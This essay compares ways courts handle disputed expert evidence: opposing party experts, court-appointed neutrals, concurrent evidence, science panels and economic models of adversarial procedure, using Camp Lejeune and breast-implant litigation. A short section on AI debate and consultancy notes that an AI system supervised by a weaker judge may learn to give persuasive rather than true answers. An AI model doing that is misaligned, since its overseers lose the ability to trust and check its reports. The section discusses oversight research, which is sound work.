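# Court-appointed experts, concurrent evidence and science courts

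## Why judges and juries need help with experts, and the designs proposed

Courts and public officials often have to settle questions of fact that only specialists understand, such as whether a chemical causes cancer or whether a surgeon met the accepted standard of care. They rely on expert witnesses, people whom the law allows to give opinions because of their training, and these experts often disagree. Ordinarily, each side brings its own expert and attacks the other's. For more than a century, lawyers and scientists have proposed alternatives, including experts appointed by the court, concurrent evidence (rival experts testifying in one session) and the science court (a public hearing before scientist-judges). Here, "tribunal" means the judge, jury, administrative panel or official who must decide the question.

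Conflict between experts is routine. Federal judges interviewed for *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), a study for the research centre of the US federal courts, called conflict over scientific or technical evidence very common. Of 38 judges who described their latest trial, 29 said it had involved such evidence. All 38 had appointed an expert at some point, so they may see more technical cases than their colleagues.

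### A dispute about contaminated water

Camp Lejeune is a US Marine Corps base in North Carolina where the water was contaminated for decades. In 2022 Congress gave anyone exposed to the water for at least 30 days the right to sue the federal government. People filed more than 400,000 claims, according to Stanford Law School's *Camp Lejeune and Veterans' Fight for Government Accountability* (2025), and about 3,000 lawsuits were pending in the spring of 2025. Lawyers divide the scientific issue in such suits into general causation, which is whether the chemical can cause the disease, and specific causation, which is whether it caused this plaintiff's disease.

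The Justice Department, which is defending the suits, hired Dr. Goodman as an expert, and she found too little evidence to link the water to diseases such as Parkinson's and kidney cancer. Her opinion contradicts the findings of the government's own Department of Veterans Affairs (WUNC, *Judge tosses reports by DoJ expert witness in Camp Lejeune water contamination*, 2026). Frank Bove, a retired federal scientist, also disputes the Justice Department's position on kidney cancer and cites federal research against it (Weston, *Federal scientist challenges Justice Department's kidney cancer defense in Camp Lejeune litigation*, 2026). To find out who is right, a judge would have to weigh epidemiological studies, estimate how much of each chemical people took in and for how long, and decide what findings about groups mean for one patient, which legal training doesn't prepare judges to do. The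 first trial ended in October 2026, and the parties were still waiting for a ruling in early November (Weston, *Camp Lejeune litigation gains momentum as judge allows evidence from first trial*, 2026). The scientific evidence will carry over into the second trial, so one judge's reading of it may affect far more than one family.

In 1901 Learned Hand, then a young lawyer and later one of the most admired American judges, asked how jurors can judge between two statements that rest on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own" (quoted in Hans and Saks, 2018, *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*). The only reason to call an expert is that jurors lack the knowledge to decide the question themselves. When a second expert contradicts the first, jurors need that same knowledge to choose between them.

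Saks (2023) considers it more of an illusion than a solution for jurors to fall back on judging which expert is more credible. An expert can be sincere and fluent but still wrong. Judges are hardly better equipped to evaluate experts. In 1995 a federal appeals judge, whom Hans and Saks also quote, described himself and his colleagues as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

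Hand thought the practice of calling experts as witnesses was a historical accident. Earlier courts had put people with relevant experience on the jury, or had asked skilled people for advice, which the court was free to reject. By 1911 he was calling for "unpartisan and authoritative scientific assistance", a phrase quoted at the start of *Expertise on Trial* (2018). A tribunal that hears a single neutral expert doesn't have to choose between two, but it has nobody to tell it when that expert is wrong.

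### How an ordinary trial tests an expert

A party expert is a witness whom one side chooses, pays and calls to testify. That side's lawyer begins with direct examination, asking questions that let the expert give an opinion and the reasons for it. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines, looking for weak data, unstated assumptions, earlier statements inconsistent with the testimony, or a financial interest. The first lawyer may ask further questions to counter the cross-examination. The other side's expert is questioned in the same way, often days later, and the two experts may never address each other.

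In a jury trial, the jurors decide the facts and the judge decides the law, while in a bench trial the judge decides both. The Camp Lejeune cases are bench trials because the district court struck the plaintiffs' demand for a jury in February 2024. The plaintiffs' lawyers challenged the denial in a *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024) to the Supreme Court.

The burden of proof determines the outcome when a judge or jury cannot decide. In an ordinary civil suit, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Congress set a lower standard for Camp Lejeune plaintiffs, who need to show only that the water was at least as likely as not to have caused their illness. A judge who found two opposing experts on causation equally convincing would therefore have to rule against the plaintiff in an ordinary suit, but for the plaintiff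 on that issue in a Camp Lejeune suit. But the burden of proof does not help a judge work out whether the evidence is evenly balanced.

### The judge as gatekeeper

American judges can also keep an expert from testifying at all. Following *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about polygraph evidence, many courts asked whether scientists in the field generally accepted the expert's method. The Supreme Court rejected general acceptance as the sole test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which families blamed birth defects on the anti-nausea drug Bendectin. Since *Daubert*, when one side objects to an expert, the trial judge may admit the testimony only after concluding that the expert more likely than not used reliable methods and applied them properly to the case.

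The Court offered five factors, which the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) sets out for judges: whether anyone has tested the theory or could, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, the standards that govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. No single factor is decisive. When the Bendectin case returned to the appeals court, the judges excluded the families' experts, who had done their research on causation solely for the litigation, had not put it through peer review and had not explained their methods.

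A generalist judge's view of the science can decide a lawsuit, because excluding one side's experts can end the case. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the trial judge excluded experts who would have testified that industrial chemicals called PCBs promoted a man's lung cancer, then gave judgment for the defendants without a trial. The Supreme Court held that appeals courts may overturn such exclusions only for abuse of discretion, which gives trial judges wide latitude and means their rulings will often stand.

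The text of the federal rule, as reprinted by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has expressly required since December 2023 that the side offering an expert demonstrate reliability. In the Camp Lejeune litigation, the parties disagreed about how the lower standard of proof affected expert testimony. On one day in September 2025, the government moved to exclude plaintiffs' experts for relying on the "at least as likely as not" standard, and the plaintiffs moved to exclude government experts for not applying it, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina in *In re Camp Lejeune Water Litigation*. *Camp Lejeune Orders Set Standards For Experts, Allow Some Offset Of Damages* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that three of the four judges held in 2026 that the Act does not relax the rule on admissibility. Under that holding, plaintiffs can prove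 that the water caused a disease by showing even odds, but even odds that an expert's testimony is reliable are not enough to admit it. The court had already struck Goodman's reports that March.

*Daubert* does not solve Hand's puzzle. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected at the time that it required judges to become "amateur scientists", and Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, argues for scrapping it because it gives lay people a task they lack the knowledge to perform. Judges are also not supposed to prefer one valid theory to another, so when two opposing experts both pass the test, both testify, and the tribunal must still choose between them without the knowledge to do so.

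Cheng proposes that judges and juries ask what the relevant scientific community believes, instead of which expert is right, and that their verdicts be required to follow its consensus. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* supports that emphasis and agrees that judges and juries typically cannot decide technical questions on conflicting testimony. The proposal looks strongest where scientists in a field agree and one party has hired a dissenter. It offers less where scientists are divided, though courts would find those disputes hard under any rule.

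### Who chooses the expert

In common-law systems, such as those of England, the United States and Australia, the parties traditionally select and present the evidence, including the experts. In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, the judge takes a larger part in establishing the facts and usually chooses the expert. *The Proof of Guilt*, a book on English criminal trials, lists the judge's position as umpire and the examination of witnesses by question and answer among the features that puzzle foreign lawyers.

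Hess (2001), in *Judges Cooperating with Scientists*, explains that party control is meant to promote the search for truth, keep the judge impartial and let people run their own cases. Hess also reports critics' arguments that the judge-led system may examine the facts less rigorously, because nobody has the job of making each side's best case, and that a judge who investigates early may form a view that later evidence cannot shift. Critics of party control complain that it produces partisan experts. Most of the reforms borrow something from the judge-led model while keeping the parties' right to object.

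### The designs

When the parties call opposing experts, each side picks its own, the lawyers question them, and the judge or jury decides. Defenders of this method rely on each side to expose the other's errors.

The court, rather than either party, chooses a court-appointed expert. Both sides can question the expert, and the judge or jury remains free to disagree. English civil procedure allows a similar arrangement, the single joint expert, whom the two sides instruct together. A technical adviser, chosen by the judge, works more privately, explaining the evidence without testifying. Hess therefore regards technical advisers as one of the sharpest departures from the adversary system.

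Concurrent evidence, nicknamed "hot tubbing", keeps the parties' own experts but has them testify together. *Merton and the Hot Tub* (Edmond, 2009) describes the Australian version, in which the experts comment on each other's opinions and may question each other, and the judge and lawyers also ask questions. The experts have usually met beforehand and written a joint report listing what they agree on, what they dispute and why. In most Australian civil cases, a judge then decides without a jury.

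Other designs shift more of the work away from judges and juries. A court can appoint a special master to manage part of a case, or to hear evidence and make or recommend findings. A science panel is a small group of scientists appointed to answer a scientific question on which a lawsuit depends. In a science court, which would operate outside ordinary litigation, scientists would argue a disputed factual question in public before scientist-judges, who would rule on the facts but not recommend policy. Hess instead uses "science court" to mean a permanent court staffed by technically trained judges.

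| Design | Who picks the expert | Who asks the questions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing party experts | Each side | Lawyers for both sides | Judge or jury |
| Court-appointed expert | The court | Both sides; the judge may join in | Judge or jury |
| Single joint expert | Both sides together | Both sides | Usually a judge |
| Technical adviser | The judge | The judge | The judge |
| Concurrent evidence | Each side | Experts, judge and lawyers | Usually a judge |
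| Special master | The court picks the master | The parties, before the master | The master makes or recommends findings; the court retains control |
| Science panel | The court, or the parties by agreement | The panel investigates | The panel answers the scientific question; its force depends on the terms of appointment |
| Science court | The organisers | Scientist-advocates and scientist-judges | Scientist-judges on the facts; officials on policy |

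### Debate and consultancy

Researchers who study how to oversee AI face a version of Hand's puzzle. If an AI system knows more than its supervisor, the supervisor cannot check an answer by redoing the work, and the system may have learned to give persuasive answers rather than true ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, much as opposing experts do at a trial. In consultancy, a single system defends whatever answer it is assigned while the judge questions it, which is closer to a trial where only one side has brought an expert. In open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to defend. This makes it more like a court-appointed expert, although nothing guarantees that it is neutral.

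### Where the designs part

People who favour different designs often disagree about facts, including why experts are partisan. Mike Partain, an advocate for Camp Lejeune victims, said of Goodman's conclusion that "that's what they paid her to do". Partain is not neutral, but many judges also suspect that hired experts say what they are paid to say, and Edmond traces Australia's reforms largely to this suspicion. If being chosen and paid by one side biases experts, appointing neutral ones should help. A joint session with the same hired experts might help less, unless facing a colleague restrains them. Some disagreement between experts may also be honest, and no method of appointment will remove that.

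A jury or judge may defer to a neutral expert and simply adopt the opinion because it comes from "the court's expert." That would be good when the expert is right but bad when the expert belongs to one camp in a live scientific dispute, and the tribunal has no independent way to tell which situation it is in. How much this matters depends on how closely tribunals follow neutral experts in practice and whether cross-examination can still reduce the expert's influence.

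The remaining dispute is over whether having opposing sides challenge each other's evidence reveals the truth. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named vigorous cross-examination and contrary evidence as the proper means of attacking shaky but admissible testimony. This assumes that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, even when the judge or jury could not have found the error alone. If so, a judge can learn from two partisan experts what neither would have volunteered. Otherwise, the better performer has the advantage, and a second expert may leave the judge more confused than the first did.

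## The case for opposing experts and cross-examination

Lawyers and judges who defend the ordinary trial argue that an expert who wants one side to lose has a strong reason to look for mistakes in that side's evidence. A toxicologist working for a chemical company will go through the plaintiffs' main study line by line, looking for a badly chosen comparison group, while one asked by the court for an overall view might read the study once. If the company's expert finds a weakness, the company's lawyer can question the plaintiffs' expert about it in front of the judge.

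Many American judges have held this view. In a study for the Federal Judicial Center, Cecil and Willging asked 81 federal judges why courts so rarely appoint their own experts, and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system. One said that lawyers were "pretty good about shooting holes in each others' experts" and that the jury could sort out who was credible. Another, who had been a litigator for thirty years before becoming a judge, saw no reason why a judge would be better than the lawyers at finding a first-rate expert.

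Defenders of opposing experts also question whether court-appointed experts would be neutral. Several judges in the study doubted that they could find a truly neutral expert, and one pointed out that a judge can't assess an expert's neutrality any better than the parties can. Keith Findley, a law professor quoted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Is an adversarial justice system compatible with good science?*, accepts that independent experts can sometimes reduce bias, but thinks it dangerous to assume that they will be neutral. When each side picks its own expert, the judge at least knows that there is a dispute and which way each expert may lean. If the judge hears only one expert, he or she may never learn that others in the field disagree.

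An open dispute also leaves a record for a higher court to examine. In *Information provision and monitoring of the decision maker*, Iossa and Palumbo modelled a judge who might abuse the power to decide. They found that appeals restrain such a judge better when the parties supply the information than when an independent investigator does. Party control also has value apart from accuracy, because the people whose health or money is at stake choose which evidence to present.

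### When opposed parties reveal the facts

Economists have studied when a contest between interested parties brings out the truth. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) models parties who can hide facts but cannot forge them. For instance, a company could leave an unfavourable study out of its evidence but couldn't invent a favourable one.

A shrewd, well-informed judge may not need a second party. Suppose the judge knows that a company has safety tests on a product. If the company withholds the results, the judge can assume the worst. Any company with better results than that, even mildly bad ones, would therefore do better to disclose them. Only a company with the worst possible results would gain nothing by disclosing them, and the judge would already have assumed those results. But this works only if the judge knows what the company could have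 shown and what it wants, which is a lot to expect of a generalist.

An unsophisticated judge takes the evidence at face value and draws no conclusion from what is missing. Opposed interests can make up for these limitations. Suppose the judge has seen only part of the evidence and is about to award too much in damages. The defendant knows the missing facts and would pay less if the judge saw them, so produces them. If the judge is about to award too little, the plaintiff does the same. The process can settle only at the award the judge would have made with all the facts, and the judge doesn't need to search for evidence or be suspicious of either party.

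Adding parties doesn't help unless their interests conflict. Two manufacturers of the same drug compete for customers, but both would want to hide evidence that it causes birth defects. Milgrom and Roberts found that where interests conflict only in part, the judge may need both competing parties and a good deal of scepticism.

The parties must also already have the facts and be able to present them cheaply. Emons and Fluet (2016) added a cost of reporting to this kind of model and found that opposed parties typically do not reveal everything. The judge may do better by barring one of them from reporting.

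### Why pay two partisans to search

Somebody usually has to pay for tests, search records and read the literature before there are any facts to reveal. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that two partisans will do this more thoroughly than one neutral. In their model, as restated by Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) in *Sequential Advocacy*, a decision-maker can choose action A, choose action B or leave things as they are. An action is justified only if there is evidence for it and none for the other. Otherwise, the best choice is to leave things as they are. The decision-maker cannot write a contract that pays for effort or evidence, because an outsider could not verify either, but can make pay depend on the final decision.

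Suppose a search for evidence on one cause costs $10,000 and succeeds half the time. A neutral hired to investigate two causes, A and B, earns a bonus if the decision-maker chooses either one instead of leaving things as they are. Searching on A alone gives the neutral a 50% chance of the bonus. Searching on both also gives a 50% chance, because two successes cancel out and the neutral earns the bonus only when exactly one search succeeds. The second search costs $10,000 and gains the neutral nothing, so no bonus, however large, will persuade someone who cares only about money to carry it out. A bonus for leaving things as they are would be worse, since the neutral could collect it by doing nothing.

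The decision-maker could instead hire two advocates and pay each one only if that advocate's cause wins. A's advocate wins when the search on A succeeds and the search on B fails, which happens 25% of the time. A bonus of $40,000 therefore covers the advocate's search cost on average, and the same bonus works for B's advocate. Both searches take place, and the decision-maker pays $20,000 on average, which equals their total cost.

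The timing of the advocates' searches can raise the amount the decision-maker must pay. Once A's advocate has found evidence, B's advocate can no longer win outright, and can at best return the decision to where things stood. To keep B's advocate searching, the decision-maker must pay for that result too, so advocates sometimes collect money without finding anything. Beniers and colleagues show that having the advocates search in turn is cheaper, because the decision-maker can set the later advocate's reward after seeing what the earlier one found. However, searching in turn makes the decision slower or the search less complete.

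The argument is weaker when something other than the final decision motivates the neutral expert. A court-appointed scientist who charges by the hour doesn't lose money by finding evidence on both sides, and may care about their reputation among colleagues. But *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the analysis to contracts that reward information directly and concludes that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

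More searching for evidence doesn't guarantee a better decision, because each side chooses what to show the judge. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a judge who relies on each side's most favourable piece of evidence with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. Neither method was always better. The parties know more, but the investigator's sample isn't slanted. Kim (2017), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, found a similar trade-off. A litigant may pay for an expert when a judge would consider the cost too high, but the same amount of advice leads to a more accurate decision when it comes from the judge's own expert.

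Courts can also appoint a neutral expert while letting the parties keep their own. *Court-Appointed Experts and Accuracy in Adversarial Litigation* (Kim and Koh, 2018) presents a model in which appointing an expert reduces errors overall, even though the parties then have less incentive to supply expert information themselves. The incentive argument is therefore a good reason to let the parties keep their own experts, but not to refuse a neutral one as well.

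### What a judge can learn from silence

A judge has to decide even when neither side can prove its case. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two opposed parties. Shin assumed that an arbitrator investigating alone would be as well informed, on average, as the parties. Listening to the parties still led to better decisions, because the arbitrator could use the burden of proof to learn something when the evidence looked inconclusive.

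In a small example, the truth is equally likely to favour party A or party B. A finds proof with probability 0.9 when the truth favours A, and B finds proof with probability 0.5 when it favours B. Nobody can forge proof, and each party hides any proof that would help the other.

The judge hears no proof 10% of the time if A is right and 50% of the time if B is right. Hearing no proof is therefore five times as likely when B is right, so a judge who then rules for B will be correct in five cases out of six. Counting the cases with proof as well, this judge rules correctly every time when B is right and 90% of the time when A is right, or 95% overall. A judge who instead tosses a coin when there is no proof rules correctly only 85% of the time, because one party produces proof in 70% of cases and the coin gives the right answer in half of the remaining 30%.

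If a neutral investigator replaces the parties and finds proof with probability 0.7 (the average of 0.9 and 0.5) whichever side is right, the judge is again right 85% of the time. The investigator is equally likely to fail in either case, so the judge learns nothing from a failure and can only guess.

| Source of proof | Ruling when there is no proof | Right when A's case is true | Right when B's case is true | Right overall |
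|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties | For B | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Two parties | Coin toss | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Two parties | For A | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Neutral investigator | Coin toss | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The contest does better than the neutral only because A is more likely than B to find proof. If each found proof with probability 0.7, the judge would learn nothing from silence, and the contest would be no better than the neutral. Once silence counts in B's favour, the result depends only on whether A finds proof, so shifting ability from B to A improves the judge's decisions. In a working-paper version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns of this kind, where each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of the arbitrator's own information.

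To benefit, the judge has to know which party is better placed to find proof. As the table shows, a judge who picks the wrong party does worse than one who tosses a coin. Real courts also have less freedom than Shin's arbitrator, since the law usually puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff even when the defendant controls the evidence.

Cecil and Willging describe a dispute over a planned school for disabled children on a site that the plaintiffs said lay on a seismic fault. Outstanding experts on both sides had become advocates, and the defendants had refused access for tests that might have settled the question. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had failed to prove their case, but thought this unfair and was reluctant to leave a question of children's safety unanswered. The judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended tests that ruled out the danger.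 Ruling against the plaintiffs without the tests would have led to the same result, but only by luck, because their failure to prove the danger was not evidence that the site was safe.

### What cross-examination adds

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The legal historian John Langbein replied that this was "nothing more than an article of faith", and the judge Marvin Frankel warned that a skilful lawyer can "make a truthful witness look like a liar". Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, quote all three and note that there is little theory or evidence about how cross-examination works.

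In their own model, a plaintiff presents a favourable piece of evidence and may be hiding a decisive unfavourable one. If the defendant can't produce the hidden piece, the defendant's lawyer questions the plaintiff or the plaintiff's expert to suggest that something is missing. Some honest witnesses fail this test and some dishonest ones pass.

The cross-examiner wants even an honest witness to fail, and so chooses the harshest questioning that the judge will still take seriously. When the witness fails, the judge is left at even odds on the case itself, so a ruling for the defendant is wrong half the time. Given the same evidence, the judge makes as many mistakes as without cross-examination, but more of them favour the defendant. Both sides also investigate less, the defendant because they can rely on questioning instead of finding evidence, and the plaintiff because their evidence is less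 likely to win the case.

Re-examination by the plaintiff's own lawyer repairs much of the damage, because the lawyer can ask the question that the cross-examiner avoided. In one of Fluet and Lanzi's numerical examples, the judge decides correctly 76.8% of the time without any questioning, 73.7% with cross-examination alone and 77.4% with both. The share of honest plaintiffs who fail drops from 44% to about 5%. With a different set of possible questions, however, even the two together do slightly worse than no questioning, at 76.0%. These figures come from illustrative values, so they don't measure how real trials perform, but they show that cross-examination needs safeguards.

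Ordinary trials already allow re-examination. Tribunals and disciplinary panels often restrict it, but the model is a reason to allow it unless the panel asks the follow-up questions itself. Fluet and Lanzi find that an impartial questioner with the same ability to test the witness could do as well as the two lawyers together. A judge with no training in epidemiology probably lacks that ability, while a lawyer advised by a hired epidemiologist knows what to ask.

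### Claims the judge cannot check

These results concern verifiable evidence, which a party could not produce if the claim were false and which the judge can recognise as proof. An authentic laboratory record showing a solvent in a well is verifiable evidence of contamination. An expert's statement that "in my opinion, the exposure caused this cancer" is closer to a bare assertion, which a party can make just as easily when it is false.

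Opposed interests stop being an advantage when experts can only make bare assertions. Beniers and colleagues cite an earlier result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that when a speaker can manipulate information, communication improves as the speaker's interests come closer to the listener's. If two experts want opposite verdicts and can prove nothing, each will back their own side whatever the truth, and the judge will learn nothing from hearing both. In laboratory tests reported in *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), competing bare claims did not bring less skilled listeners up to the level of more skilled ones, but penalties for lying, a threat of verification or an exchange of reasons did.

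Expert testimony contains some claims that a judge can check and others that the judge has to take on trust. A judge can check that a study exists and that it reports a doubled risk of kidney cancer. Whether the researchers made enough allowance for smoking is a matter of professional judgement, so the judge has to take somebody's word for it. The same is true of a rigorous proof if the judge cannot follow it. A statistician may find a calculation conclusive when the judge can only treat it as another assertion.

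The contest therefore works best against omissions. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the example of an academic author who would never fabricate results but can present them selectively. If that author testifies, the opposing expert can show the judge the results that were left out. A slanted judgement about what the results mean is much harder to expose. If being paid by one side shifts an expert's sincere opinion, there may be no hidden document to find.

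### Unequal money

Each side also needs enough money to investigate. In *Expert Asymmetry*, Granato, Callister and Pang (2026) examined the court records of every American securities class action filed from 2008 to 2018 that survived the first attempt to have it dismissed. In these cases, shareholders sue a company together for misleading them. Callister, Granato and Pang report in a summary for the website ProMarket that economic experts for the defence charged an average of $1,149 an hour, against $839 for the plaintiffs' experts. The defence experts were also more likely to have doctorates and posts at highly ranked universities. Of 140 experts who appeared more than once, 89% worked only for plaintiffs or only for defendants.

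The researchers attribute the gap to how the lawyers are paid. The plaintiffs' law firm pays for experts in advance, receives nothing if the case fails and typically keeps about 25% of a settlement. If $100,000 of further expert work would move the expected settlement by $300,000, the defendant gains $300,000 by paying for it, but the plaintiffs' firm gains only $75,000 in fees and recovers the $100,000 only if there is a settlement. The study did not establish how often the better-funded side won a case it should have lost, and a more expensive expert isn't necessarily more accurate. But the study does suggest that unequal spending is built into class actions, and the researchers conclude that judges should appoint experts more often.

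One side's lack of money may also encourage the other to spend. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, presents a model in which an adversary collects less evidence when it becomes more expensive for them, and their opponent collects more. People in their laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicted.

At the extreme, one side has no expert. Of the 45 judges in Cecil and Willging's study who had appointed an expert only once, 13 did so because at least one party had failed to offer expert testimony, usually for lack of money. In one case, a family said that a contaminated water supply had injured them, but their lawyer had not hired an expert to show that the children were harmed. The judge could have ended the case there, and suggested that he would have if no children had been involved.

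Shin's reasoning offers a partial answer. A judge who knows that one side is poor can treat its silence as only weak evidence against it, and expect more from the side that could afford to look for proof. In the example above, the judge would rule against A, who had a 90% chance of finding proof, if A produced none. A judge who must rule against whichever party has the legal burden cannot make that adjustment.

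### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

An opponent with the money and motive to search for a flaw in an argument may still be unable to show the judge where it is. For example, the argument that contaminated water caused one person's illness depends on a chain of estimates, each resting on further assumptions. If the argument has twenty steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all twenty are sound is only about 67%. The opposing expert can therefore have good reason to doubt the conclusion without being able to name a single step that is probably wrong.

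In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the party who benefits from a missing fact produces it. Here the opponent may not know which fact to produce, or may find the faulty step but need an hour of statistics to explain it. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, found that advocates put more effort into gathering information than a judge would, but that a judge-led inquiry is more accurate when the advocates' contest has severe communication problems. Kim's model is not specifically about long arguments, but a flaw the opponent understands and cannot explain to the judge affects the decision much as an undiscovered flaw would.

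Cross-examination can also make a sound argument look weak. A lawyer can question every step of a long, correct analysis, and a judge who cannot evaluate the answers may count the number of objections against it. The judge can limit this by making the opposing side choose the step most likely to be wrong and spending the available time on that step. This helps when the error lies in one place and the opposing side knows where, but much less when the doubt comes from many small uncertainties, none worth an objection by itself.

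## The case for an expert appointed by the court

When each side calls its own expert, the judge or jury hears one specialist for each answer, however the field is divided. Suppose that 90 of the 100 toxicologists qualified to testify think a chemical does not cause a certain disease. The plaintiff's lawyer needs only one of the other ten, and even calling toxicologists at random would find one after about ten calls on average. The judge or jury then hears one expert on each side, just as they would if the field were evenly split.

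Rebecca Haw, a law professor quoted in Vanderbilt University's *Dueling witnesses* (2012), describes a "99-1 problem". If 99 experts think the earth is round and one thinks it is flat, jurors who hear one of each may conclude that scientists are divided about 50-50. She points out that courts don't even take a random sample of experts.

Choosing even one expert at random would be a large improvement. A toxicologist drawn by lot would state the majority view 90% of the time. If the court drew three and followed their majority, it would get the field's majority view 97.2% of the time, because all three would hold it in 72.9% of draws and exactly two would in another 24.3%. The table gives the same calculation for other fields, treating each draw as independent.

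| Split in the field | Two party experts | One random neutral states the majority view | Majority of three random neutrals does | All three neutrals agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | One each way | 99% | 99.97% | 97% |
| 90 to 10 | One each way | 90% | 97.2% | 73% |
| 60 to 40 | One each way | 60% | 64.8% | 28% |

These figures measure agreement with the field, and the field can be wrong. But a tribunal that can't evaluate the science has little reason to side with the ten experts against the 90. The advantage of appointing a neutral expert shrinks as the field becomes more divided, and a judge who hears only one neutral can't tell which row of the table applies. A panel helps, because three neutrals who all agree are much more likely to come from a field with a clear majority.

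A neutral expert also has no client to please. Judge Richard Posner, who has been urging courts since the 1990s to appoint experts, wrote in a price-fixing case that jurors may not fully understand a neutral expert but will know that he "has no axe to grind". Sidak (2013) quotes the remark with approval in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*. Reisinger, in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels*, makes the more modest claim that a neutral expert may give jurors a reference point for judging the parties' own experts.

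### Rule 706, step by step

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives American federal judges their clearest power to appoint an expert witness. The drafters worried about lawyers who shop for experts, experts who sell their opinions and reputable scientists who avoid the courts. They expected few appointments, but thought that the mere possibility of one would have "a sobering effect" on the parties' experts.

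Either side can ask the court to appoint an expert, or the judge can propose it without a request. The judge may order the parties to show cause, meaning give any reasons against it, and may ask them for nominations. The judge can then choose someone both sides accept or someone else, as long as that person is willing to serve.

The judge must tell the expert what to do, either in writing or at a conference that the parties can join. The expert must report any findings to the parties. Each side can question the expert under oath before the trial, in a deposition. Either side or the judge can call the expert to testify, and both sides can cross-examine the expert, including the side that called the expert.

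In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares the judge sets. Public money pays for the expert in criminal cases and in suits over compensation for property that the government has taken. The judge may tell the jury that the court chose the expert, but doesn't have to. The parties may still call their own experts alongside the neutral one. As of December 2025, the rule was last amended in 2011, when it was reworded without a change in meaning.

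Sidak describes how this worked in *Monolithic Power Systems v. O2 Micro*, a patent case. The trial judge ordered the two companies to agree on a technical expert, which they did after several failed attempts. The judge gave the expert written instructions, made the companies share the fee and let their own experts attack or support the testimony. He told the jurors that the expert was independent but that they should not give the testimony extra weight for that reason. The court's expert agreed with Monolithic's expert, and Monolithic won. O2 Micro argued on appeal that the appointment had burdened its right to a jury trial, but the appeals court rejected that argument in 2009.

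Four out of five judges who answered Cecil and Willging's survey had never appointed an expert. Robertson (2010) writes in *Blind Expertise* that doubts about the accuracy of court appointment are legitimate. Paying the expert is a particular obstacle when one party is poor.

### Technical advisers, joint experts and the German court expert

An American judge can also appoint a technical adviser, who doesn't testify. No federal rule governs these appointments, so the power comes from a court's inherent authority to get the help it needs. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a case involving complex economic theories. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) quotes the appeals court's expectation that such appointments would be "hen's teeth rare". The court recommended that judges put a full job description on the record and that advisers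 swear at the end that they had followed the ground rules.

Hess thinks these limits are too weak, because appeals courts defer heavily to the trial judge's decision to appoint. The Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges with life tenure and protected pay. A judge who relies too much on an adviser gives some of that power to someone who has neither protection.

In England, when both sides want expert evidence on an issue, the court can direct them to use a single joint expert. The two sides choose the expert together, and if they can't agree, the court can pick from a list they supply. Each side can send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and the two normally share responsibility for the fee. Unlike an expert appointed under Rule 706, a joint expert usually replaces the parties' own experts. A party who dislikes the report can put written questions to the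 expert, but needs the court's permission to rely on a different expert.

German civil judges have more control over expert evidence. The judge decides whether the case needs an expert, frames the questions and directs the expert's work. The judge usually chooses the expert too, but must accept anyone both parties agree on. Either party can challenge an expert for bias on the same grounds as it could challenge a judge. The expert normally writes a report, and the parties can object to it and question the expert in court. The judge can reject the report, and can also order a second one from another expert. A party may commission a private report, but the court treats it as part of that party's argument, not as independent expert evidence.

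### The breast implant litigation

In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants, alleging that the implants caused connective tissue diseases such as lupus. The federal courts sent the cases to one judge, Sam Pointer in Alabama, to prepare them for trial. He had received more than 27,000 by October 1999. He returned about 70 to Oregon, where Judge Robert Jones had to decide whether to exclude the plaintiffs' experts. Each judge appointed four neutral scientists. Hooper and colleagues interviewed participants in both proceedings and attended many of Pointer's hearings.

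Judge Jones began in 1996 by asking Dr. Richard Jones, a professor of biochemistry and his first cousin, to find candidates. Dr. Jones cut a list of about 75 names to 31, and most of the people he called were interested but too busy. Many immunologists and toxicologists had worked for the manufacturers. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists were disqualified because they had endorsed a newspaper article denying any link between implants and disease, so he recruited one from Seattle. An epidemiologist, an immunologist and a biochemist completed the group. The judge appointed them as technical advisers because he wanted advice rather than more witnesses.

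The parties' experts presented their evidence over four days. Lawyers, advisers and the judge could ask about the science, but the lawyers could not ask about bias or who had funded the research. Jones then asked the advisers whether each expert had used accepted methods and reliable data, and whether the data supported the conclusions. He also asked whether studies of recognised diseases were relevant to the unusual symptoms that some plaintiffs reported.

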